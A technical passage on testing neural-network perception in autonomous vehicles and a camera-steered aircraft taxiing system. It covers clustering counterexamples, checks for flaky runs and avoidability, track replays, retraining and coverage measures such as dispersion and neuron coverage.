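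In a further experiment that did use images, Nguyen and colleagues gave three vision-language models from 2024 three frames from each of 30 scenes, along with the positions and speeds of everything in view, and asked what the car should do. GPT-4o chose correctly in 63% of ReGen's scenes, GPT-4 Turbo in 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 50%. On an older dataset, they scored 80% to 87%. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the errors are still instructive because very different scenes exposed the same weakness. The models often chose to brake when a lane change was right, whether the hazard was debris, a slow vehicle or a wrong-way driver.

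Proposed scenes also make good starting points for a search. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) built scenes from a written description and a reference photograph. On their own, the scenes exposed 37 failures in six driving systems. Two fuzzers found 33% to 124% more failures when they started from these scenes than when they started from the same number of original scenes. These are again counts of failures, not causes.

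Chang and colleagues used a language model to turn collision reports from California into 27 scenario programs. Each took about 30 seconds, plus minor corrections. For everyday traffic, they described each scene without a language model, using seven entries such as a vehicle's manoeuvre and its position relative to the test car. They then repeatedly added the scene that differed most from those already chosen. Once they had chosen 100 of the 3,232 scenes, every remaining scene differed from at least one chosen scene in at most two entries.

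### Grouping the counterexamples

Whatever search produced them, the counterexamples still need sorting. Clustering programs do this by distance, and the engineer decides what distance means.

Scenario parameters are exact and take no extra work to obtain, but many of them have nothing to do with the failure. Trajectories, such as the car's speed and the gap over time, show how a run failed, but a late brake looks much the same whatever the network missed. An image embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from a picture, with similar pictures getting similar numbers. It can reveal a shared feature that the scenario program doesn't list, such as a lamp post behind every missed pedestrian. Embeddings can also group images by street or brightness, so it helps to crop the frame around the pedestrian.

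Six invented counterexamples from the pedestrian crossing show how much depends on the choice.

| Run | Clothing | Parked car | Sun | Car speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orange | Orange | 27° | 9.2 m/s |
| 2 | Orange | Orange | 32.5° | 12.8 m/s |
| 3 | Orange | Orange | 49° | 9.2 m/s |
| 4 | Dark | White | 5.5° | 9.2 m/s |
| 5 | Dark | Blue | 7° | 12.8 m/s |
| 6 | Dark | Black | 6° | 12.2 m/s |

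The program links two runs if the distance between them is no greater than a threshold, and all runs connected by links form a group. For sun and speed, the program divides each quantity by its range and then takes the straight-line distance. For colours, the distance is the number of colours that differ.

| Features | Threshold | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and speed | 0.2 | Five: runs 5 and 6 together, the rest alone |
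| Sun and speed | 0.48 | Two: runs 1, 3, 4 and runs 2, 5, 6 |
| Sun and speed | 0.55 | One |
| Colours | 0 | Four: runs 1, 2, 3 together, the rest alone |
| Colours | 1 | Two: runs 1, 2, 3 and runs 4, 5, 6 |
| Colours | 2 | One |

Clustering on sun and speed with a threshold of 0.48 gives the correct number of groups but puts the wrong failures in them. The program has separated slow cars from fast ones, and each group mixes both defects. A sensible number of groups is therefore not evidence that the groups are right. Repeating the clustering with other features and thresholds shows which groups keep appearing, and those deserve the most trust.

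Published results show the same disagreement between features. For the CARLA driver trained by reinforcement learning, DiCriTest's failures covered more than four times as many cells as MDPFuzz's, but the driver behaved more similarly across them than across MDPFuzz's. Chu and colleagues attribute this to different parts of the parameter space leading to similar failures.

Parashar and colleagues tested how a real four-legged robot followed speed commands and found two symmetric groups of failures. They describe no camera images. They report that the robot failed at high commanded speeds because it approached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. Both groups may therefore come from the same feature of the test area.

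### Naming a cause and testing it

An engineer can name a group by comparing how often each parameter value occurs in it and in the random runs. An orange parked car that appears in every member of the group but in only 25% of the random runs is a strong lead, while a van that appears in 35% of the group and 33% of the random runs is not. The later rounds of a search make a poor comparison because nearly every scene in them has an orange car, including those that pass.

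An obvious explanation can also be incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues found a scene in an existing driving dataset where 16 of 17 annotations correctly gave a traffic sign as a reason for stopping but missed an emergency vehicle that also contributed.

The test is to rerun failing scenes with only the suspected factor changed, as Chakraborty and Bansal did when they covered the runway marking. Ten orange failures might give these results:

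| Change | Scenes that still fail |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Parked car white | 1 |
| Clothing grey | 0 |
| Sun 5° higher | 9 |

Changing either colour removes the failure, so the combination is the cause. Raising the sun is a control. If it had also removed the failure in most of the scenes, they would have been borderline cases that almost any change could fix. The scene that still fails with a white car is worth examining separately. All 40 runs take about 27 minutes.

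Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar pair of scenes in which a car ahead stops, once with working brake lights and once with broken ones. A driving model that slows down only when the lights work is relying on them instead of on the other car's motion.

The reverse test keeps the suspected cause and changes everything else. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for language-model agents, which involve no camera. If an agent forgot to save the result of analysing a spreadsheet, the program builds three new tasks that also require saving, such as a database query, and counts how many produce the same error. Other errors, such as a wrong calculation, don't count. The equivalent test for the pedestrian crossing would keep orange on orange, redraw all other parameters, and count only the collisions in which the network missed the pedestrian. Three scenes are too few if the cause produces the failure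 only some of the time. A defect that shows in half of all suitable scenes has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in none of the three.

The engineer should start this sorting before running the falsifier. In the invented example, the 500 random runs at the pedestrian crossing would contain about 31 orange failures and seven dark ones. Testing both causes takes 80 of the 500 runs set aside for the falsifier. The engineer can then exclude both combinations and use the other 420 runs to look for defects that random testing missed.

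## Checking that a failure is real, avoidable and caused by perception

A group of counterexamples with the same suspected trigger, such as orange clothing in front of an orange car, doesn't yet justify retraining the camera network. The simulator may have caused the collisions, the planner may have braked too late, or no car could have stopped in time. An engineer can tell these explanations apart by checking a few failing scenes from each group, starting with the checks that take the least work.

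### Repeating the run

The engineer first reruns the scene with the same parameters, random seed and settings. Many simulators don't reproduce a run exactly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes among the reasons.

Software testers call a test flaky if identical runs give different verdicts. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. Because these figures differ so much, engineers need to measure the rate on their own setup.

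The original run doesn't count towards the result, because the search selected it for failing. A scene that fails in only half of all runs has a 3% chance of failing five repeats in a row, so five failures are good evidence that the problem is persistent. Five passes are weaker evidence against it, since a scene that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all five. The setup sheet reserves 40 runs for these repeats, enough to run eight failures five times each.

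A failure that recurs only sometimes may still be a real defect. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of Apollo in the SVL simulator were not fully reproducible, and gives Apollo's own non-deterministic behaviour as a main reason. Software that behaves non-deterministically in a simulator will probably do so on the road too.

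To find the source of the variation, the engineer compares the logs of two runs and looks for the first difference. If the camera images or their arrival times differ before the driving software's output does, the variation comes from the simulator or an overloaded computer. If the output differs first, the variation comes from the driving software.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant differences between identical CARLA runs, and identified collisions and heavy computer load as key contributors. The comparison should therefore stop at the first contact, and the log should include the computer's load.

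### Replacing the network's output with the truth

If the failure recurs, the engineer reruns the scene with perfect perception and everything else unchanged, as in 20 of the checking runs on the setup sheet. If the car now passes, the network's errors were necessary for the failure. If it still fails, the camera system is not the sole cause.

The planner should receive only what a perfect camera could see, with the network's normal delay. Otherwise it would react to a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a van, and the run could pass for the wrong reason.

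In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied this check to TaxiNet, the camera-steered aircraft. Boeing supplied the network without describing its training images, so the testers didn't know in advance where its gaps might be. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, at different times of day and in different weather. It had to get to within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

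The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs. When Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples with the true distance and heading, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so they attributed all the failures to the network.

That result shows that the fault is in the network, but not which feature of the image misleads it. TaxiNet performed erratically on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright and easy to see. Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They then fixed the starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with shadows and once without. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared in the runs without shadows.

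A network that converts images directly into steering commands produces no position estimate that the engineer could replace with the true position. The engineer can instead replace the whole network with a simple controller that steers by the true position. If that controller passes, the failure was avoidable, but the engineer can't tell from this test whether poor vision or poor decisions caused it, because the network handles both.

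### Working out whether any controller could have avoided it

If the controller avoids the failure when given perfect perception, the failure was avoidable. Only scenes that still fail with perfect perception need a separate check of whether the failure could have been avoided.

For a car, comparing the gap with the stopping distance is often enough to show whether a collision was avoidable. The car on the setup sheet needs 16.8 m to stop from 14 m/s, so braking can't prevent a collision with a pedestrian who appears from behind a van 10 m ahead. The engineer should also simulate the strongest possible swerve to either side, since a car that can't stop in time may still be able to steer around the pedestrian. For vehicles with more complicated motion, Yang and Ozay's backward calculation finds the states from which disturbances can make any controller fail.

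Whether the failure is avoidable also depends on when the run starts. The collision is unavoidable once the pedestrian appears, but a planner that slowed to 10 m/s beside the van a few seconds earlier could have prevented it, because the car needs only 9.1 m to stop from that speed. If the run starts too late for the car to slow down, the engineer should move the start earlier before deciding.

It is better to exclude scenes with unavoidable failures before the search begins. Fremont and colleagues chose TaxiNet's starting ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time. Chakraborty and colleagues allowed starting states closer to the runway's edge, and found some that gave the aircraft too little room to turn, so it left the runway at every time of day and under both cloud conditions.

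These checks lead to the following verdicts.

| Repeat runs | Perfect perception | Best possible driving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure disappears, and the simulator caused the difference | Not needed | Not needed | Simulator artefact |
| Failure recurs | Passes | Not needed | Perception fault, if the images are realistic |
| Failure recurs | Fails | Passes | Planning or braking fault |
| Failure recurs | Fails | Fails | Unavoidable |

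A scene can contain both a planner fault and a perception fault. If the planner brakes too late even with perfect perception, the network may also have missed the pedestrian. Testers should therefore rerun the original scene with the camera after repairing the planner.

### Checking that the scene can occur

The constraints in the scenario program exclude only the impossible layouts that someone anticipated. The engineer should therefore watch the failing run for objects that overlap, float above the road or move in ways no person could.

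Recorded drives offer stronger evidence. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, search them for scenes that match a Scenic program. The search uses labels attached to the recordings, such as the position, type and lane of each road user, and works in four steps:

1. Convert the program into a set of state machines, one for each road user, that describe what each may do next.
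2. Choose which recorded road users could play the parts in the program.
3. Check whether the program could have produced the opening scene.
4. Follow the recording step by step, and accept it if every road user keeps to its state machine for a minimum time.

In one program, a car follows its lane and changes lane once it is between 1 and 15 m from a stationary car. A recording in which the car changes lane at 10 m matches the program, because 10 m is within that range.

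Kim and colleagues tested the search on 20 video clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with five clips for each of four scenarios. It was right for 16. Of two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o was right for 12 clips and Claude 3.5 for nine, although they also had to point out the matching road users. Wrong labels caused all four of the search's errors. In one, the labels for a car turning left switched between a left and a right turn. The search becomes slow in crowded scenes, because eight road users can fill eight parts in 40,320 ways.

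A match shows that the scene happens in real traffic. If the search finds no match, the scene may still happen, because the collection may be small or come from a single city. The labels may also leave out relevant details. If they don't record colours, the search can find pedestrians crossing in front of parked cars, but someone has to look through the clips for orange jackets.

### Replaying simulated failures on a track

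A failure can pass all these checks and still depend on something the simulator gets wrong. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between simulation and reality by repeating simulated tests with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, stopped and walked on. Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, so the results don't show how well failures of camera networks carry over from simulation to a real car.

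They built a digital copy of the site and simulated 1,294 versions of the scene. About 2% of the runs broke the rule that the centres of the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 m apart. They then chose seven test cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
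| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures recurred on the track in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and in one of those the car hit the dummy. The safe cases stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). If the simulated results were unrelated to the track results, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The rates are uncertain. With only eight runs of the simulated failures, the true recurrence rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91%, and all eight runs came from two scenes.

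Individual runs differed much more than the verdicts suggest. One safe case had a smallest distance of 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m in its first track run. Another produced distances from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs. Fremont and colleagues give several possible reasons:

- The car may have started from a slightly different place because of GPS error.
- A person started the dummy by hand after a countdown, because the platform had no suitable automatic trigger.
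- The simulator didn't fully model the vehicle's motion, possibly including the effect of a slight uphill slope.
- The simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one, and rendered images differ from photographs.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which changed its timing.

To separate errors in setting up the track tests from errors in the simulator, they simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The largest deviation between the real and simulated paths ranged from 5 to 11, on a scale that counts a metre and a second equally. Between repeats of the same simulation, it ranged from 1.1 to 3.7. Correcting the timings therefore left a gap that random variation alone doesn't explain.

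They also replayed the logs of the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same test case, Apollo broke the rule because its planner alternated between yielding and overtaking. Planning faults caused four of the six unsafe runs, a perception fault caused one, and a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path caused the other. Since a system can fail for different reasons in the same scene, engineers should determine the cause from the log of each track run, not from the simulation.

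Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day to do about 25 runs. At that rate, a team can replay perhaps one or two scenes from each group of failures.

### Comparing rendered images with real ones

Simulators can differ from each other as well as from reality. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators, Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG, and the car took quite different paths. It is therefore useful to check whether a failure recurs in a second simulator. If it does, a peculiarity of the first simulator is less likely to be the cause. If it doesn't, the engineer still has to find out which simulator is wrong, and whether the images or the physics caused the difference.

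An engineer can check more directly with real images, by running the camera network on recorded clips that match the failing scene and counting how often it misses the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues propose using their search to find such clips, but their experiment measured only how well the search finds them, not whether failures recur on them. Because the recording car's route is already fixed, this test can show that the network misses a pedestrian but not whether a collision would follow.

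When no matching recording exists, the team can photograph the suspected combination at a closed site and render the same scene from the same camera positions, so that distance and viewing angle don't affect the comparison. If the network misses the pedestrian only in the rendered images, the failure is probably an artefact of the renderer.

### Retraining and testing on fresh scenes

To repair a perception fault, engineers usually add images of the failing situation to the training data and retrain the network. The simulator can label these images automatically because it has the true position of every object. In VerifAI, Dreossi and colleagues offer three ways to choose the images: pick failing scenes at random, pick the ones most similar to each other, or generate new scenes that follow the main patterns of variation among the failures.

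The engineer needs two new sets of scenes to check the repair, since the network may have learned the particular images used for retraining without learning to handle the situation. One set keeps the suspected cause and resamples everything else, to test whether the defect is gone. The other comes from the original distribution, to test whether retraining has made the network worse at anything else.

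Fremont and colleagues first trained three new versions of TaxiNet, each with the same number of images and the same training settings as the original. They tested the new versions on randomly drawn scenes, as they had the original.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
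| Extra scenes from the two problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

If each row is based on about 4,000 runs, chance could explain the difference between 82% and 83%, but not the drop from 3.9% to 0.6%. Most of the improvement came from training on a wide range of positions, times and weather, which also removed the dependence on time of day and clouds.

The last version targeted a failure that the broader training hadn't removed. About 1,450 m along the runway, another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. Half of this version's training images came from around the crossing and 35% from the first 400 m, where the network also struggled. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing but still strayed several metres from the centreline. Along the rest of the runway, this version did worse than those trained on general scenes. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly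 not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is only a prototype.

Adding failure images to the existing training data worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the version that met the requirement in 82% of runs, added 20% more images to its training data and trained it further. The figure rose to 85% with images of general scenes, stayed at 82% with scenes from a distribution that a cross-entropy search had concentrated on failures, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone. Dreossi and colleagues, by contrast, cite their earlier work as showing that training on counterexamples is effective. Given the TaxiNet result, engineers should compare such training with training on the same number of ordinary images.

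In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues retrained another version of TaxiNet on images from states that led the aircraft off the runway. They kept the original training data and duplicated the failure images until there were enough to influence the network. The set of dangerous starting states shrank by 20%. At Atlanta airport, which had supplied none of the added images, the network's average error fell by 10% over 125 runs. But the aircraft did worse from some starting states there, and failed where another runway joined from the right.

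### Adding a fallback controller

The same paper adds protection against failures that remain after retraining. A second network predicts from each camera image whether the aircraft will leave the runway during that run. Each time the network gives a warning, a fallback controller reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. If the warnings continue, the aircraft eventually stops.

With this fallback and the original steering network, the share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. Chakraborty and colleagues measured retraining and the fallback separately, so the two percentages can't be added to predict the effect of using both.

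Part of the 42% may come from the aircraft model. In its equations, the turning rate doesn't depend on speed, so a slower aircraft turns more tightly, whereas a real aircraft that steers with its wheels turns more slowly as it loses speed. The system also processes 25 images a second, so stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds of continuous warnings, but the calculation covers only 10 seconds. Some states may therefore count as safe only because the slowed aircraft hasn't reached the edge when the calculation ends.

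The warning network caught 99.2% of dangerous images on average in tests that included two new runways. At San Francisco it caught 99.9%, but only about 71% of its classifications were correct. It gave many false alarms, so an aircraft with this fallback would often slow down there unnecessarily.

### One collision from first repeat to verdict

In a hypothetical failure at the pedestrian crossing, a person in orange walks at 1.4 m/s in front of a parked orange car. The car under test approaches at 12.8 m/s and is 33 m away when the pedestrian starts walking. The network doesn't detect the pedestrian until the car under test is 11.5 m away, and the car hits them at about 6 m/s.

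The engineer repeats the run ten times, and the car hits the pedestrian in nine of them. In the other run, the network recognises the pedestrian at 16.6 m and the car stops 2.3 m short. In the logs, the images and their arrival times are identical across runs until the network's outputs diverge, so the variation comes from the driving software, not the simulator.

With perfect perception, the car brakes as soon as the pedestrian steps into the road and stops in all ten runs. It needs 14.3 m to stop and has 33 m available. The collision was therefore avoidable, and the planner and brakes work correctly in this scene when they receive correct information.

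A search of recorded drives returns 30 clips of people crossing in front of parked cars. Two of the people wear orange, but none of the parked cars is orange. Orange clothes and orange cars are both ordinary, so a person in orange can cross in front of an orange parked car, though this probably doesn't happen often.

The team then photographs a colleague in an orange jacket in front of an orange car from 40 camera positions and renders the same 40 views.

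| Background | Missed in rendered images | Missed in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Orange car | 34 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| White car | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

The network misses the pedestrian more often in the simulator than in real photographs, but it still misses the pedestrian in more than half of the photographs with the orange car, so the failure is a perception fault.

After retraining, the engineer tests 60 new scenes with the same two colours and 500 new scenes from the original program. None of the 60 ends in a collision, so the failure rate for that colour combination is below 5% with 95% confidence. Among the 500, collisions involving dark clothing under a low sun are as frequent as before, so that defect needs a separate repair. The 560 runs take a little over six hours.

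## Judging how many of the failure modes have been found

After repairing the orange-clothing defect, the engineer testing the pedestrian crossing still has the dark-clothing defect to fix, and there may be other defects that no run has triggered. Engineers use "coverage" for three quantities: how much of the scenario space the tests reached, how much of the boundary between passing and failing scenarios they traced, and how many of the failure modes they found. A high value for one is weak evidence about the other two. A thousand evenly spread runs can all miss a failing region smaller than the gaps between them, and a search can trace the edge of one failing region in detail without finding another.

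### How much of the scenario space the tests reached

Dispersion measures the largest gap between tests. It is the greatest distance that any scenario in the space can have from its nearest test:

$$\text{dispersion}=\max_x\,\min_i\,d(x,x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the tested scenarios. Suppose there is one parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and four tests at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The scenario farthest from any test is 0.6, which is 0.3 away from both 0.3 and 0.9, so the dispersion is 0.3.

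Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference, over all intervals that start at 0, between the share of the tests inside the interval and the interval's length. The interval from 0 to 0.3 contains three of the four tests, or 75%, but 30% of the range, so the star discrepancy is 0.45. Four evenly spaced tests, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, would score 0.125 on both measures.

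Corso and colleagues define star discrepancy as the maximum over all subregions, not only those that start at zero. Under this definition, the example would score 0.55, because the interval from 0.1 to 0.3 contains 75% of the tests but covers only 20% of the range. Anyone comparing published values should check which definition the software uses.

Dispersion depends entirely on the largest gap, so it can give a poor score to tests that are otherwise well spread. Corso and colleagues describe an alternative that averages a score over the points of a grid. Each point scores 1 if a test lies exactly on it, 0 if the nearest test is at least one grid spacing away, and a proportional value in between. The four tests have a coverage of 60% on a grid at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but only 44% on a grid of nine points from 0.1 to 0.9. Readers therefore need the grid spacing to interpret a coverage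 percentage.

None of these measures accounts for how the software behaves. In the cross-entropy example, the system failed when the sun was between 9.6 and 10.8 degrees, which is about 2% of the range. About 46 evenly spaced tests would guarantee a hit on any band that wide. If a failure depended on all five continuous parameters of the pedestrian crossing, each within a band that narrow, the same guarantee would take $46^5$, or about 206 million tests.

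The 1,000 search runs are too few to cover even a coarse division of that space. Splitting each continuous range in half gives 32 boxes for each of the 48 combinations of colours and car models, or 1,536 in total. A quarter of them contain no allowed scene, because a fast pedestrian with a long head start has crossed before the car arrives. Even if every run tested a different one of the remaining boxes, about 13% of those boxes would be left untested.

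If some scenarios are unreachable, a fixed coverage target may be impossible to meet. Corso and colleagues suggest stopping instead when the increase in coverage per additional test falls below a threshold. This works only if the tests are still spreading across the space, because a falsifier that keeps testing one failing region also adds almost nothing to coverage, even though most of the space may be untested.

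Discrete parameters have no natural distance between their values, so their coverage has to be measured separately. The testing framework Paracosm uses dispersion for continuous parameters and, for discrete ones, counts the combinations of values tested, as with a covering array. For the pedestrian crossing, an engineer could report how many of the 48 combinations had at least five runs, and the largest gap in sun height and car speed within each combination.

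### When more failures cover less

Dispersion and discrepancy can also describe the counterexamples alone, instead of all the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way for two falsifiers that control a car driving in front of several others. A run counts as a counterexample if the cars behind have an accident while the falsifier's car stays safe. The system under test, adaptive cruise control with a rule for changing lanes, didn't use a camera, so the results concern the search methods and not vision failures.

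One study compared a cross-entropy search with reinforcement learning, running each four times with 1,000 simulations. It scored coverage using features of the outcome, such as which cars collided, how soon, and how often cars accelerated hard. Lower scores mean better coverage.

| Test and method | Counterexamples | Discrepancy | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon, cross-entropy | 528 | 0.111 | 0.954 |
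| Single-lane platoon, reinforcement learning | 104 | 0.094 | 0.903 |
| Multi-lane highway, cross-entropy | 118 | 0.092 | 0.852 |
| Multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning | 155 | 0.147 | 0.830 |

In the platoon example, the cross-entropy search found five times as many counterexamples but covered less by both measures. Adding a point to a set can never increase its dispersion, so the larger set had an advantage, yet its dispersion was still higher. Many of its counterexamples must have had similar outcomes.

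On the multi-lane highway, the measures conflict. Reinforcement learning's largest gap was slightly smaller, but its counterexamples were less evenly spread. This could happen if most were bunched together and a few were far from the rest. Chang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning covers slightly more, but they cite only the platoon scores as support.

Comparing the methods after an equal number of simulations also favours reinforcement learning, because it took 7.2 seconds per simulation on the highway, while the cross-entropy search took 2.2. In the same time, the cross-entropy search could have run more than three times as many simulations.

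### Covering an abstract model of traffic

Instead of measuring distances between scenarios, an engineer can divide the possible situations into a finite list and count how many the tests produced. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, do this for a car on a highway with two other cars nearby:

1. Draw a three-by-three grid around the test car, which occupies the middle cell. Each of the other cars can be in any of the remaining eight.
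2. Define an abstract scenario as the two cars' cells at one moment and their cells at a later moment. This gives $8^4$, or 4,096 scenarios.
3. Use a model checker, a program that searches a formal model for a particular sequence of events, to work out how the cars can move between those cells without colliding.
4. Translate the result into commands for the CARLA simulator, adding details such as the weather.
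5. Run the simulation and check whether the cars really passed through the chosen cells. Only runs that did so count towards coverage.

The last step matters because a plan in the abstract model doesn't guarantee that the situation will occur in the simulator. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 abstract scenarios and had the model checker produce a plan for each, so coverage in the abstract model was 100%. They then simulated each plan with four kinds of weather and three starting positions, for a total of 1,728 runs per driving agent. They tested four agents published in 2022 and 2023, all of which used cameras and three of which also used lidar.

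| Agent | Abstract scenarios covered, of 144 | Crashes in 1,728 runs | Covered scenarios with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 90 | 253 | 32 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 86 | 228 | 24 |
| TCP | 64 | 19 | 1 |
| LAV | 35 | 222 | 5 |

The model checker assumed a constant cruising speed, but the agents' speeds varied by up to 1 m/s, so the other cars often missed their cells. TCP stopped whenever a car approached in the next lane. It rarely crashed, but it failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs, and many of the planned situations never occurred. The low coverage here is partly due to the agent's own behaviour, and the remedy is to make the other cars respond to the test car's position.

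More than two thirds of InterFuser's crashes happened in runs that didn't follow their abstract scenario. These runs don't count towards coverage, but Goyal and colleagues still report them to the user as failures in unexpected situations.

The choice of 144 scenarios also affects the percentage. Goyal and colleagues picked them partly to avoid symmetrical duplicates, but removing scenarios that differ only by swapping the two cars or mirroring left and right would still leave about 1,000 of the 4,096. They cut the rest by judging which situations were interesting. InterFuser's 90 scenarios are 63% of the 144 selected, but 2% of all 4,096.

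For a camera system, the grid's greatest weakness is that it leaves out appearance. In one abstract scenario, InterFuser hit a car that cut in during heavy rain at night but didn't crash in the other three kinds of weather. CARLA's weather changes only the camera images, not the grip of the tyres. Under this criterion, the scenario would have counted as covered after a single sunny run. An abstract model for testing vision therefore needs categories for light, weather, colour and background as well as positions.

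### Tracing the edge of a failing region

Boundary coverage measures how well a search has located the line between passing and failing. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards. The test involved no camera or other perception. They varied six parameters, such as the weather and the speed at which the spin begins, with two to four values each, and ran all 1,152 combinations in CARLA, of which the controller passed 195.

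They define the boundary as the set of passing combinations that have a failing neighbour, where neighbours differ by one step in one parameter. If $\partial F$ is the whole boundary and $E$ the set of tested combinations, boundary coverage is

$$R=\frac{|\partial F\cap E|}{|\partial F|}.$$

A search with fewer trials was replayed on the stored results to see how much it would have found. It tests the extreme combinations, repeatedly halves the distance between a pass and a failure, probes the middle of the space, and then tests the neighbours of every pass. The search stopped after 631 trials and found 181 boundary combinations, a boundary coverage of 92.8%.

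The search scored 100% on another measure, the share of each parameter's values that appeared in at least one trial. No parameter had more than four values, so four well-chosen trials out of 1,152 would have been enough to reach that score. The score did not reveal that the search had missed 14 passing combinations in two small clusters surrounded by failures. All 68 trials that the search ran in those two areas failed.

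A falsifier may miss a small island of failures even after running dozens of passing tests around it. Chandra Shekar and colleagues recommend probing the interior more densely where such islands matter.

Boundary coverage is measured against the complete boundary, which was known only because every combination had been run. Engineers testing a camera system in a large space can't compute it, but they can report how precisely they have located the edges of known failures. If the network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing at a sun height of 5 degrees and detects the same pedestrian at 60, six more runs, each halving the interval, can locate a change from fail to pass to within a degree. If results vary between repeats, each step needs several runs. This method measures the size of a known failing region but gives no information about regions that the search never entered.

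### Neuron coverage

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the neural network. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains why by comparison with ordinary software, where a test suite that executes only half of the program's statements can't find a bug in the other half. Counting executed statements doesn't help with a neural network, because it runs practically the same code for every image.

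*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test image:

$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ in at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

The standard set of 10,000 test images reached neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks that read handwritten digits. *DeepXplore* presented such results as evidence that neuron coverage is a good measure of how comprehensive the tests are.

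A later, more detailed version divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into equal sections and counts the sections that tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and there are five sections, tests with outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two of them. Another version counts outputs outside the training range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes neuron coverage and five related measures, and applies it to several networks, including TaxiNet's.

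For neuron coverage to be useful, tests that increase it should reveal more defects or lead to better networks. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) checked both on nine image classifiers and four image datasets, repeating and extending an earlier study. They divided generated test images into those that increased coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. The retrained networks didn't differ significantly in quality. Methods designed to increase coverage also found fewer misclassified images than methods that followed the network's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the error.

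Other work supports this. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers modified a gradient method to also increase neuron coverage, and it became worse at finding misclassified images. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had earlier reached the conclusion stated in its title.

Retraining on images from gradient methods didn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, so the two kinds of method find different defects. This is a reason to keep the coverage-driven tests and to include varied image changes, such as blur and rotation, but it doesn't make the coverage percentage a measure of safety.

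A likely reason for the weak results is that many failures depend on combinations of features. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in orange clothing in front of an orange car. An image of orange clothing in front of a white car and another of grey clothing in front of an orange car may together activate every neuron that responds to the failure image. The failure image would then add nothing to neuron coverage.

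These experiments tested classifiers on single images, not vehicles in closed loop. They still give engineers little reason to use neuron coverage as a stopping criterion.

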